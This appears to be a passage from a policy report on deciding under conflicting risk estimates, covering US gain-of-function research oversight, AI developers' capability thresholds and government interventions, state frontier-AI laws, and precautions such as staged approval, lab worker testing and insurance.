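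According to GAO, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had referred four projects for this review by July 2025. HHS accepted three after the researchers changed or removed parts of the work, and did not fund the fourth. In two of the four cases, the reviewers suggested ways to reduce the risk and increase the benefit, but agreed with the researchers that no safer method could answer the same question.

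The published total of four cases in more than seven years leaves out projects that changed before department-level review. A committee at the NIH's infectious disease institute screens proposals first. If it decides that one needs department-level review, the applicants can drop or modify the risky part instead. Readers can't tell from the total how often applicants did this, or how many dangerous proposals the screeners missed.

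GAO criticised this kind of gap in January 2026. It found that HHS procedures for assessing risk were broadly consistent with US biosafety guidance, but that agencies did not publish much of what the reviews produced. In December 2024, for example, HHS agencies reported to a presidential adviser on the risks they had found in dual-use research, which others could misuse to cause harm, and on measures to reduce those risks. They did not give the public the same information. GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, though officials at two of the agencies favoured releasing general information of this kind.

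Security and commercial secrecy justify withholding some details, but an agency should still be able to publish totals. Without totals, an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers are strict, or whether the same reviewers would reach the same decision twice. GAO examined the procedures, so its report does not settle whether HHS judged the individual risks correctly.

A decade of reviews had not settled the argument about benefits either. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

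### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it required special review for more studies, though not as many as a proposal from the previous year would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter rules for a decade, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would still not give the public detailed information about the research it evaluated. The new policy again described risk in words, without a numerical limit.

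The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order was not based on a new risk estimate. Experts in a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary of reactions thought its wording was broad enough to stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. NIH suspended the affected projects in June. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that there were 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

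The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Research that might fall into this category needs a favourable recommendation from a new review body before an agency can fund it.

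The ban makes much of the earlier dispute irrelevant to federal funding. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about how well his laboratory would contain an altered virus, but under the United States Government policy, a researcher cannot get a prohibited experiment approved by adding gloveboxes or quarantine. The required safety plan must ensure that the prohibited work does not happen. The ban resembles a capability threshold more than a risk threshold, because it depends more on what the experiment does to the pathogen than on the calculated chance of an escape.

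The policy avoids a calculation that nobody can check, but reviewers still have to judge probabilities. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. One reviewer might set that threshold at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000. The policy also allows reviewers to weigh an experiment's contribution to medical countermeasures against its dangers, so the dispute over benefits affects which experiments are banned.

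The government's preparedness agency, ASPR, describes the result as "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch disagrees, saying in a comment quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the "error bars" for its implementation run from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology fears it will be too restrictive, arguing that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The definition is clear enough for an experiment designed to help H5N1 spread between mammals, but much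 less clear for a study that might incidentally make a treatable bacterium resistant to one drug.

The agencies were still preparing guidance in the autumn, with deadlines of 18 October to set up the review body and 17 November to issue instructions to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both are in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described those projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance.

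The new body may address part of GAO's complaint, because it must report publicly each year on its recommendations. It can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the policy. But the funding agencies will establish the body, and it can only make recommendations to them.

### What the reactor regulator had

The Atomic Energy Commission, which commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress ended that arrangement by creating the NRC, which began work in 1975 and licenses commercial reactors regardless of who pays for them. Pathogen research has no equivalent regulator. HHS both funds the work and reviews its risks, and the 2026 ban applies only to federal money. Federally funded institutions must report similar work paid for by others, but the ban does not stop that work. GAO has repeatedly called for a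 single federal body to evaluate the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not created one by December 2025.

A permanent regulator also has reason to keep records. Reactor operators report faults and near misses, which analysts can use to correct their estimates. According to Undark, two of Gryphon's authors wrote in 2017 that the United States had no standardised or comprehensive system for tracking incidents in high-containment laboratories. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a standard template for reporting confirmed and potential infections, dangerous releases and every incident at the two highest containment levels. Comments closed in October, and NIH has not yet made a final decision.

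The NRC's 0.1% principle can be applied to influenza research. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, so laboratories that added no more than 0.1% to that rate would together cause at most one pandemic every 30,000 years on average. Splitting that limit equally among the 14 institutions that Klotz counted in 2019 would allow each a 1 in 420,000 chance of causing a pandemic per year. A stricter limit might be appropriate, because an enhanced virus could be deadlier than most natural pandemic strains.

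Lipsitch and Inglesby's whole range is far above this limit and Fouchier's estimate is far below it, so the goal would not have ended their argument, but it would have shown which part mattered most. Under the assumptions used earlier to recalculate Fouchier's chain, the risk crosses the limit when a little under a fifth of exposures go unnoticed. A funder with this goal would have known to ask for evidence on missed exposures before paying for anything else. Neither the 2017 framework nor the 2026 ban requires anyone to measure them.

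## How AI developers and governments have decided at capability thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reached a set level of ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it could not tell whether the model had reached the level that required them. OpenAI took a similar step two months later, with the same uncertainty about its own new model.

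### Safeguards before proof of danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches capability thresholds to levels of protection. Level 2, which applied to every model before Opus 4, includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Level 3 protections must withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. In May 2025, the threshold for level 3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use a CBRN weapon.

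Anthropic's policy requires the higher level of protection if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need level 3, but it could not conclude this for Opus 4. Applying level 3 to Opus 4 therefore looks compulsory, but Anthropic presented it as a precaution that the policy allowed. It also kept the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

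The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic expected them to need moderately more computing and occasionally block legitimate questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an earlier version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. At ten megabytes per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take more than two days to copy out, which gives staff time to notice.

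Outsiders could test some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them, and the company paid people who found ways around the classifiers. Anthropic's judgment about the model's abilities was much harder to check, because the company had not published enough about its uplift trial. Anthropic also met its level 3 security standard only after loosening it. Eight days before the release, it amended its policy so that level 3 no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

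In 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold and had chosen the classification as a precaution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before a High model is released, so the company had to pay for extra monitoring and users had to accept stricter limits on biology questions. An internal advisory group reviews such classifications and the company's leaders make the final decision, so no outside body could have overruled them.

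This kind of precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year if the model has crossed it. They are worthwhile if that chance is above 1%. If withholding the model would cost $2 billion a year and prevent the same harm, the chance would have to be above 40%. An inconclusive test result that puts the chance between 1% and 40% would therefore justify the safeguards but not withholding the model.

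### How developers word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* collects the biological thresholds that members used in May 2025. The thresholds are similar, but they differ on whom a model must help and what assessors should compare the model with.

| Developer | Person helped | Amount of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
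| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High level | Someone with a technical education | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High level | Someone with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

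The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the online resources of 2023, and 40% with everything available today, including older AI models. A new model raises the success rate to 50%. That is a fivefold uplift over the first baseline, 2.5-fold over the second and 1.25-fold over the third. If "significant", "meaningful" and "material" all meant a doubling, the model would cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but not Amazon's.

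If the baseline moves with the available tools, a series of small improvements could also make novices far more dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold. The Forum recognises this problem but thinks a baseline fixed to a particular year may become too rigid. It also acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what "significant" means, and that nobody has established which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

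Several developers have since changed their wording. In 2025, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By June 2026, it concerned whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. The new wording identifies a particular obstacle, so testers have something more definite to examine. Claude Mythos 5 was still not a clear case. Anthropic placed it below the upper threshold but added safeguards against novel weapons as well as known ones.

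In Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it gives people enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to a risk threshold, and capability tests alone cannot show whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI's highest risk label, "critical", has come to mean something different in practice. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, the company would stop developing a model that still rated "critical" after safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The 2023 rule might have allowed this too, if the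 access limits had lowered the rating. But readers who still took "critical" to mean that work stops would have misunderstood the announcement.

Anthropic made a more explicit change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the original promise to halt training if adequate safeguards were not ready. The new version also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that tests often fail to separate safe models from dangerous ones clearly, and that a company may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". Opus 4 and Mythos 5 both fit that description. This ambiguity is a reason to specify in advance what happens inside the zone, which a promise that applies only when a model has clearly crossed a threshold does not do.

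### Two models withdrawn and restored

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models before release. Two legal commentators criticised the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that it contained the basis of a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rule-making and accountability.

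Within two weeks the government used a different power, export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and barred the company from giving foreigners access. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, because US law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

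The US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to safeguards that Anthropic had added, whereas Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Added safeguards would reduce a danger that testers could measure, but alignment with national interests is a much vaguer standard.

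Unlike a voluntary policy, the government's order was binding on Anthropic, took effect within hours, and did not require officials to prove that the models were dangerous. But outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

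Later interventions were no easier to check. In July the administration began to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the administration's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

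In public, meanwhile, the government relied on the companies. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves".

### Anthropic's delay

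On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic now wanted better alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

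No published threshold required any of this. Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build the systems, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. On that view, a developer should ask whether its precautions are good enough as well as whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because six weeks of extra work helps only if careful work can solve the remaining problems in that time.

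The delay set Anthropic back. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

The benefit is less certain. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. This is plausible because rivals keep training and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. The estimate does not measure how much safer the next model will be, which was Amodei's main reason for waiting. Anyone can check whether training starts in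 January, but Anthropic will judge whether its alignment and security are good enough by then.

### Stopping research on codebreaking

The dispute over cryptography in late 2026 was about what developers may research, rather than which models they may release. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the NSA asked the developers to pause it.

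On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the weaknesses will become dangerous only after much more work. But neither includes a probability or a date, so they are of little help to a bank deciding how urgently to replace its encryption.

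On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said they would move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

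The companies had reportedly gone further in practice. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, two people familiar with the matter said that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied. The NSA was considering more lasting restrictions:

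- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses
- a first look for the agency at any significant finding

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. Clearance rules would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

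Refusing a bird flu experiment keeps a dangerous virus from being made, but the mathematical weaknesses this research looks for already exist. A pause can therefore help only by delaying attackers' discovery of them until most systems have changed their encryption.

Suppose the change takes seven months and foreign codebreakers have a 5% chance each month of finding the weaknesses themselves. If American research continues, it adds a 2% chance each month that someone steals the findings. An attacker then has a 39% chance of learning the weaknesses before the change is complete if the research continues, and a 30% chance if it stops. But if continued research persuaded everyone to finish in five months, the chance would again be about 30%. These figures are invented, but the two sides would need to estimate the real ones. The NSA's case depends on the chance of theft, and the laboratories'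 case depends on the chance of independent discovery and on whether early findings speed up the defence.

### What the law requires when estimates conflict

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for frontier developers, but none sets a probability of catastrophe at which a company must stop.

| Rule | Main duties | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Assess risk, set acceptance criteria, proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The criteria and the safety margin |
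| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | The thresholds and the response to them |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The standards that the framework contains |

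The EU code, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule for conflicting estimates. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define levels of risk, explain which they consider acceptable, and leave a margin for uncertainty about the assessment and the safeguards. A company whose assessors disagree widely should therefore leave a larger margin. However, the company chooses the size of the margin and may express its estimates in numbers or in words. It must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question an unreasonable choice.

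California's law mainly requires openness. A large developer must publish how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, follow its published framework, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with one alarming and one reassuring estimate can therefore act on the reassuring one if its framework allows this and it honestly finds that estimate more convincing. Its legal position would be weaker if it believed the alarming estimate but published only the reassuring one.

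New York's duties are similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Under the ban, a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable when estimates conflicted, although "unreasonable" would have been as open to dispute as "significant".

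Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or ignored its own threshold. But if the company's framework requires action only after a "significant" uplift, an auditor checking compliance can only judge whether the company's interpretation of "significant" was defensible.

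### The case for and against precautionary triggers

A precautionary trigger puts safeguards in place while the evidence is still unclear. The alternative is to wait for evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. For biological weapons, the most convincing evidence would be an attack, because no laboratory can ethically test whether a model helps someone complete and use a weapon. Anthropic said that acting early also had a practical benefit, since adopting level 3 protections for Opus 4 let it test and refine them before it needed them.

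However, a company that treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold, as a precaution, has less reason to pay for a larger trial that would settle whether it had. The company then faces the same uncertainty at the next threshold, where a mistake could be more serious. Anthropic partly fits this pattern, since it continued to test its models but still relied on small expert trials when it judged Mythos 5.

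Companies can also withdraw a voluntary precaution as easily as they adopted it. Sometimes they should, such as when a filter blocks useful medical questions to guard against a danger that turns out not to exist. But they can also relax a safeguard because it is expensive. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, a careful company need not lose business over safeguards that would not make the world safer, but the least careful developer can lead the others to lower their standards.

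A safeguard also prevents misuse only of the models that have it. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and three of them use filters that block 95% of dangerous requests. The filters stop 71% of requests overall if attackers choose a model at random, but almost none if attackers look for the unfiltered model. A law covering all four companies would remove this gap, but it would need to apply to foreign developers and to models that anyone can download.

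The most common criticism is that developers judge their own evidence. They design many of the tests, decide when a result is good enough and earn money from the models they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can reach the same conclusion as the company for less reassuring reasons. Both companies have since let in outside assessors.

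In their defense, developers know their systems best and have sometimes acted against their immediate commercial interest, as Anthropic did with level 3 and the November delay. But these decisions show only that a company can be cautious when its leaders choose to be. Moving the decision to government solves the problem only if someone can check the government's reasons, and the June export controls were harder for outsiders to assess than Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.

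### Warning levels below the threshold

One proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. The argument is that assessors need evidence about nearly the whole development process to conclude that a model can help develop a novel weapon, but they can conclude that it can't by finding just one step where it still fails. Honest assessors will therefore tend to report that a model has not crossed the threshold, even when it has removed most of the obstacles.

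Suppose building a weapon requires five difficult steps, and assessors are 80% sure for each one that the model can overcome it. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the model can overcome all five is 33%, so the assessors report that it has probably not crossed the threshold. But the chance that it can overcome at least three is 94%. A warning level set at three steps would therefore almost certainly require a response, even though the final threshold would not.

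Under this proposal, developers would define each level by a measurement, such as how long novices take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct its work. They would announce in advance which result triggers which safeguard. Developers would then have less room to reinterpret a disappointing result, and one that reached a warning level would have to justify doing nothing. Regulators could also see how a developer makes decisions in the range where most difficult cases now fall.

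The measurements would still be proxies. A model might halve the time for four steps while the fifth remains impossible, and safeguards would then burden legitimate biologists without preventing an attack. If the levels are too low, every new model will exceed them and staff will stop treating them as warnings. The developer would also choose the levels and could raise them later. These problems are reasons to choose the levels carefully and require a published explanation for any change, rather than rely on the final threshold alone.

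Some companies already use a version of the idea. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main capability levels, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cybersecurity. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, although it judged that the model had not reached the main level. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research depends on how much AI speeds up AI progress. Nobody can measure that directly, which left room for Anthropic and METR to disagree about the July 2026 models. A required score on a named test would have left less room for disagreement, though they could still have disagreed about whether the test measured the right thing.

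## Attaching conditions and collecting the missing evidence

An official can approve a project with conditions instead of approving it as proposed or refusing it. Conditions can limit the damage if the high estimate of risk is right, and some also produce evidence about which estimate to believe.

### Approval in stages

In the hypothetical proposal, critics put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and supporters consider it negligible. An official who gives the critics' estimate a 10% weight rejects the proposal, because the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit at any weight above 5%. Trying the research for a year would be a bad way to learn more, since it would expose the public to the full risk and a year without a pandemic would barely change the weight the official gives the critics' estimate.

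In a safer first stage, staff carry out the planned procedures with a harmless fluorescent liquid instead of the virus, and an outside assessor counts the spills they fail to notice. Suppose the official thinks a laboratory has an 80% chance of passing this test if the supporters are right about the risk, but a 10% chance if the critics are. A pass lowers the weight on the critics' estimate from 10% to 1.4%, and the official can approve the next stage. A failure raises the weight to 33%.

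Before the test, the official should set the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed. If the critics are right, allowing three attempts instead of one raises a laboratory's chance of passing at least once from 10% to 27%.

Later stages need stopping conditions too. An exposure that nobody reported within a day, or an alarm that staff ignored, is a better trigger than an infected worker, because an outbreak may already have begun by the time anyone notices an infection. The official should name in advance the person who can order a halt, since researchers halfway through a grant have strong reasons to continue.

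Funders and journals can both enforce such conditions. In *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*, an international group of experts proposes that both use a formal reporting standard to decide which pathogen research to fund and publish. Funders are better placed to prevent accidents, because a laboratory that submits a paper has already done the risky work.

### Removing the hazard

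Rozell doubted that any risk calculation would end the influenza dispute, and recommended the design principle of inherent safety, which means removing the dangerous material instead of relying on conventional precautions to make an accident less likely. If a laboratory uses a virus that cannot spread among people, there is no pandemic risk for Fouchier and his critics to dispute. Chemical and nuclear engineers often apply this principle, but few biologists do.

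The CDC's anthrax incident of June 2014 shows how easily people overlook reducing the hazard itself. The agency's review noted that staff could have used a strain that does not cause disease, but most of its eight recommendations concerned procedures, and only the fifth mentioned reducing the hazard.

Inherent safety also protects against deliberate misuse, which assessors find especially hard to estimate. Keeping sparks away from an explosive prevents accidents but doesn't stop a saboteur from lighting it. At the 2014 symposium, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two original bird flu studies, agreed that scientists could do some of the research with less dangerous viruses or with experiments that remove a function instead of adding one.

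However, a substitute may not stay harmless. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, describes a worker who caught HIV in 2016 from a supposedly crippled strain. She had altered the strain, and it had also picked up genetic material in the laboratory. She was working at a low safety level because the strain was supposed to be harmless. A funder should therefore ask who will check that a substitute is still harmless after each change, and require some of the ordinary precautions until that check is done.

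### Safeguards that help under every estimate

Some precautions reduce the risk by a similar proportion whether it starts high or low. One example is regular testing of laboratory workers for the virus they study, which is not standard practice even at the highest containment level. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated its effects in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

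Their model has 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people. Each person has eight close contacts on average, but a few have many more. Each run starts with one infected worker and lasts 100 days. The virus resembles the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, and each case infects about two others at first. Workers with symptoms sometimes isolate without a test. After the first positive result, the laboratory tests everyone daily.

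The team varied the number of tests per week (zero to seven), the share of infections that a test detects at its best (50% to 100%, in steps of ten points), and the delay between a positive test and isolation (zero to three days). They ran each of the 192 combinations 1,000 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least 50 people caught the virus.

| Tests per week | Chance of an outbreak: 50% detection, two-day delay | Chance of an outbreak: 80% detection, one-day delay |
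|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 19% | 12% |

Across all the settings, each additional weekly test reduced the odds of an outbreak by 20% on average. Each ten-point improvement in detection reduced the odds by 10%, and each extra day of delay raised them by 15.5%. The first weekly test cut the odds by much more than the average for testing, by 41% to 65% in the table, while each test beyond the second cut them by only about 10%. A funder on a small budget should therefore pay for weekly tests everywhere before funding any daily tests.

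These results assume that a worker is already infected, so they don't depend on how often infections happen, and Cohen and colleagues note that they therefore cannot calculate the absolute reduction in risk. But the relative reduction is useful even without an agreed accident rate. If the chance of a pandemic falls in proportion to the chance of an outbreak, weekly testing reduces a risk of 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 2,100, and Fouchier's 3 in 100 billion to between 1.4 and 2.1 in 100 billion. Testing also catches infections from unnoticed exposures, which drugs and quarantine miss.

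Whether testing is worth its cost depends only slightly on the risk estimate. Suppose each test costs $50, so that testing 20 workers weekly costs $52,000 a year, and the funder values a life at $10 million. Even with the smaller reduction of 29%, testing pays for itself if the chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people is above about one in a billion per laboratory-year. Fouchier's estimate is below that, but an official who gives the critics' estimate of 1 in 1,000 a weight of one in a million should still require the tests.

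The model excludes the added cost of false alarms. Twenty workers would take 1,040 tests a year, so a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a year. At the CDC's rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, a real infection would occur once in 500 years. Infected workers in the model isolate for an average of 10 to 16.5 days, so a laboratory would need a quick second test before isolating anyone for that long.

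The size of the reduction may also differ for influenza, because weekly testing is less likely to catch an infection in time if the virus becomes contagious sooner after infection. Even with testing, a substantial risk remains, since about a third of the simulated outbreaks were still growing near the end of the 100 days.

### Insurance or a charge for expected harm

A funder could also make the laboratory pay for the risk it creates. In 2007 a leak from poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British research site, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argue that research institutions take too many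 risks when other people pay for accidents.

One proposal is to add the expected harm to the price of a grant. Reviewers would then judge scientific merit against the full cost, and nobody would have to put a number on the benefits. The law could make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Alternatively, a public body could assess the risk and charge for it, which would also cover deliberate misuse, where a court might never establish who was liable.

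Insurers and public assessors face the same uncertainty about the risk as everyone else. If a life is worth $10 million, a pandemic that kills 20 million people costs $200 trillion, so the fair annual charge is $200 billion at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 and $6,000 at Fouchier's estimate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that insurers already price terrorism and cyberattacks, and that competition and the fear of losses would push them towards accurate prices. This argument is less convincing for pandemics, because an insurer that underprices a once-in-1,000-years pandemic could collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake, whereas one that underprices cyberattacks soon receives claims.

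No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would have to cap liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the fair premium would be $10 million a year at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 and 30 cents a year at Fouchier's estimate. The policy would cover only 0.005% of the harm. American nuclear law has a similar limit. Reactor operators buy private insurance and jointly promise more than $10 billion on top of it, but they don't have to set that additional money aside in advance.

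An insurer unsure of the total risk could still offer a discount for precautions whose relative effect is known, such as weekly testing. But if premiums rise after every reported accident, laboratories will report fewer accidents. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding such increases. They also suggest that leading journals require proof of insurance, so that the requirement also reaches laboratories in countries without a suitable law. Journals would have to become stricter, since none of the 127 in a 2012 survey reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

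### The missing data on laboratory accidents

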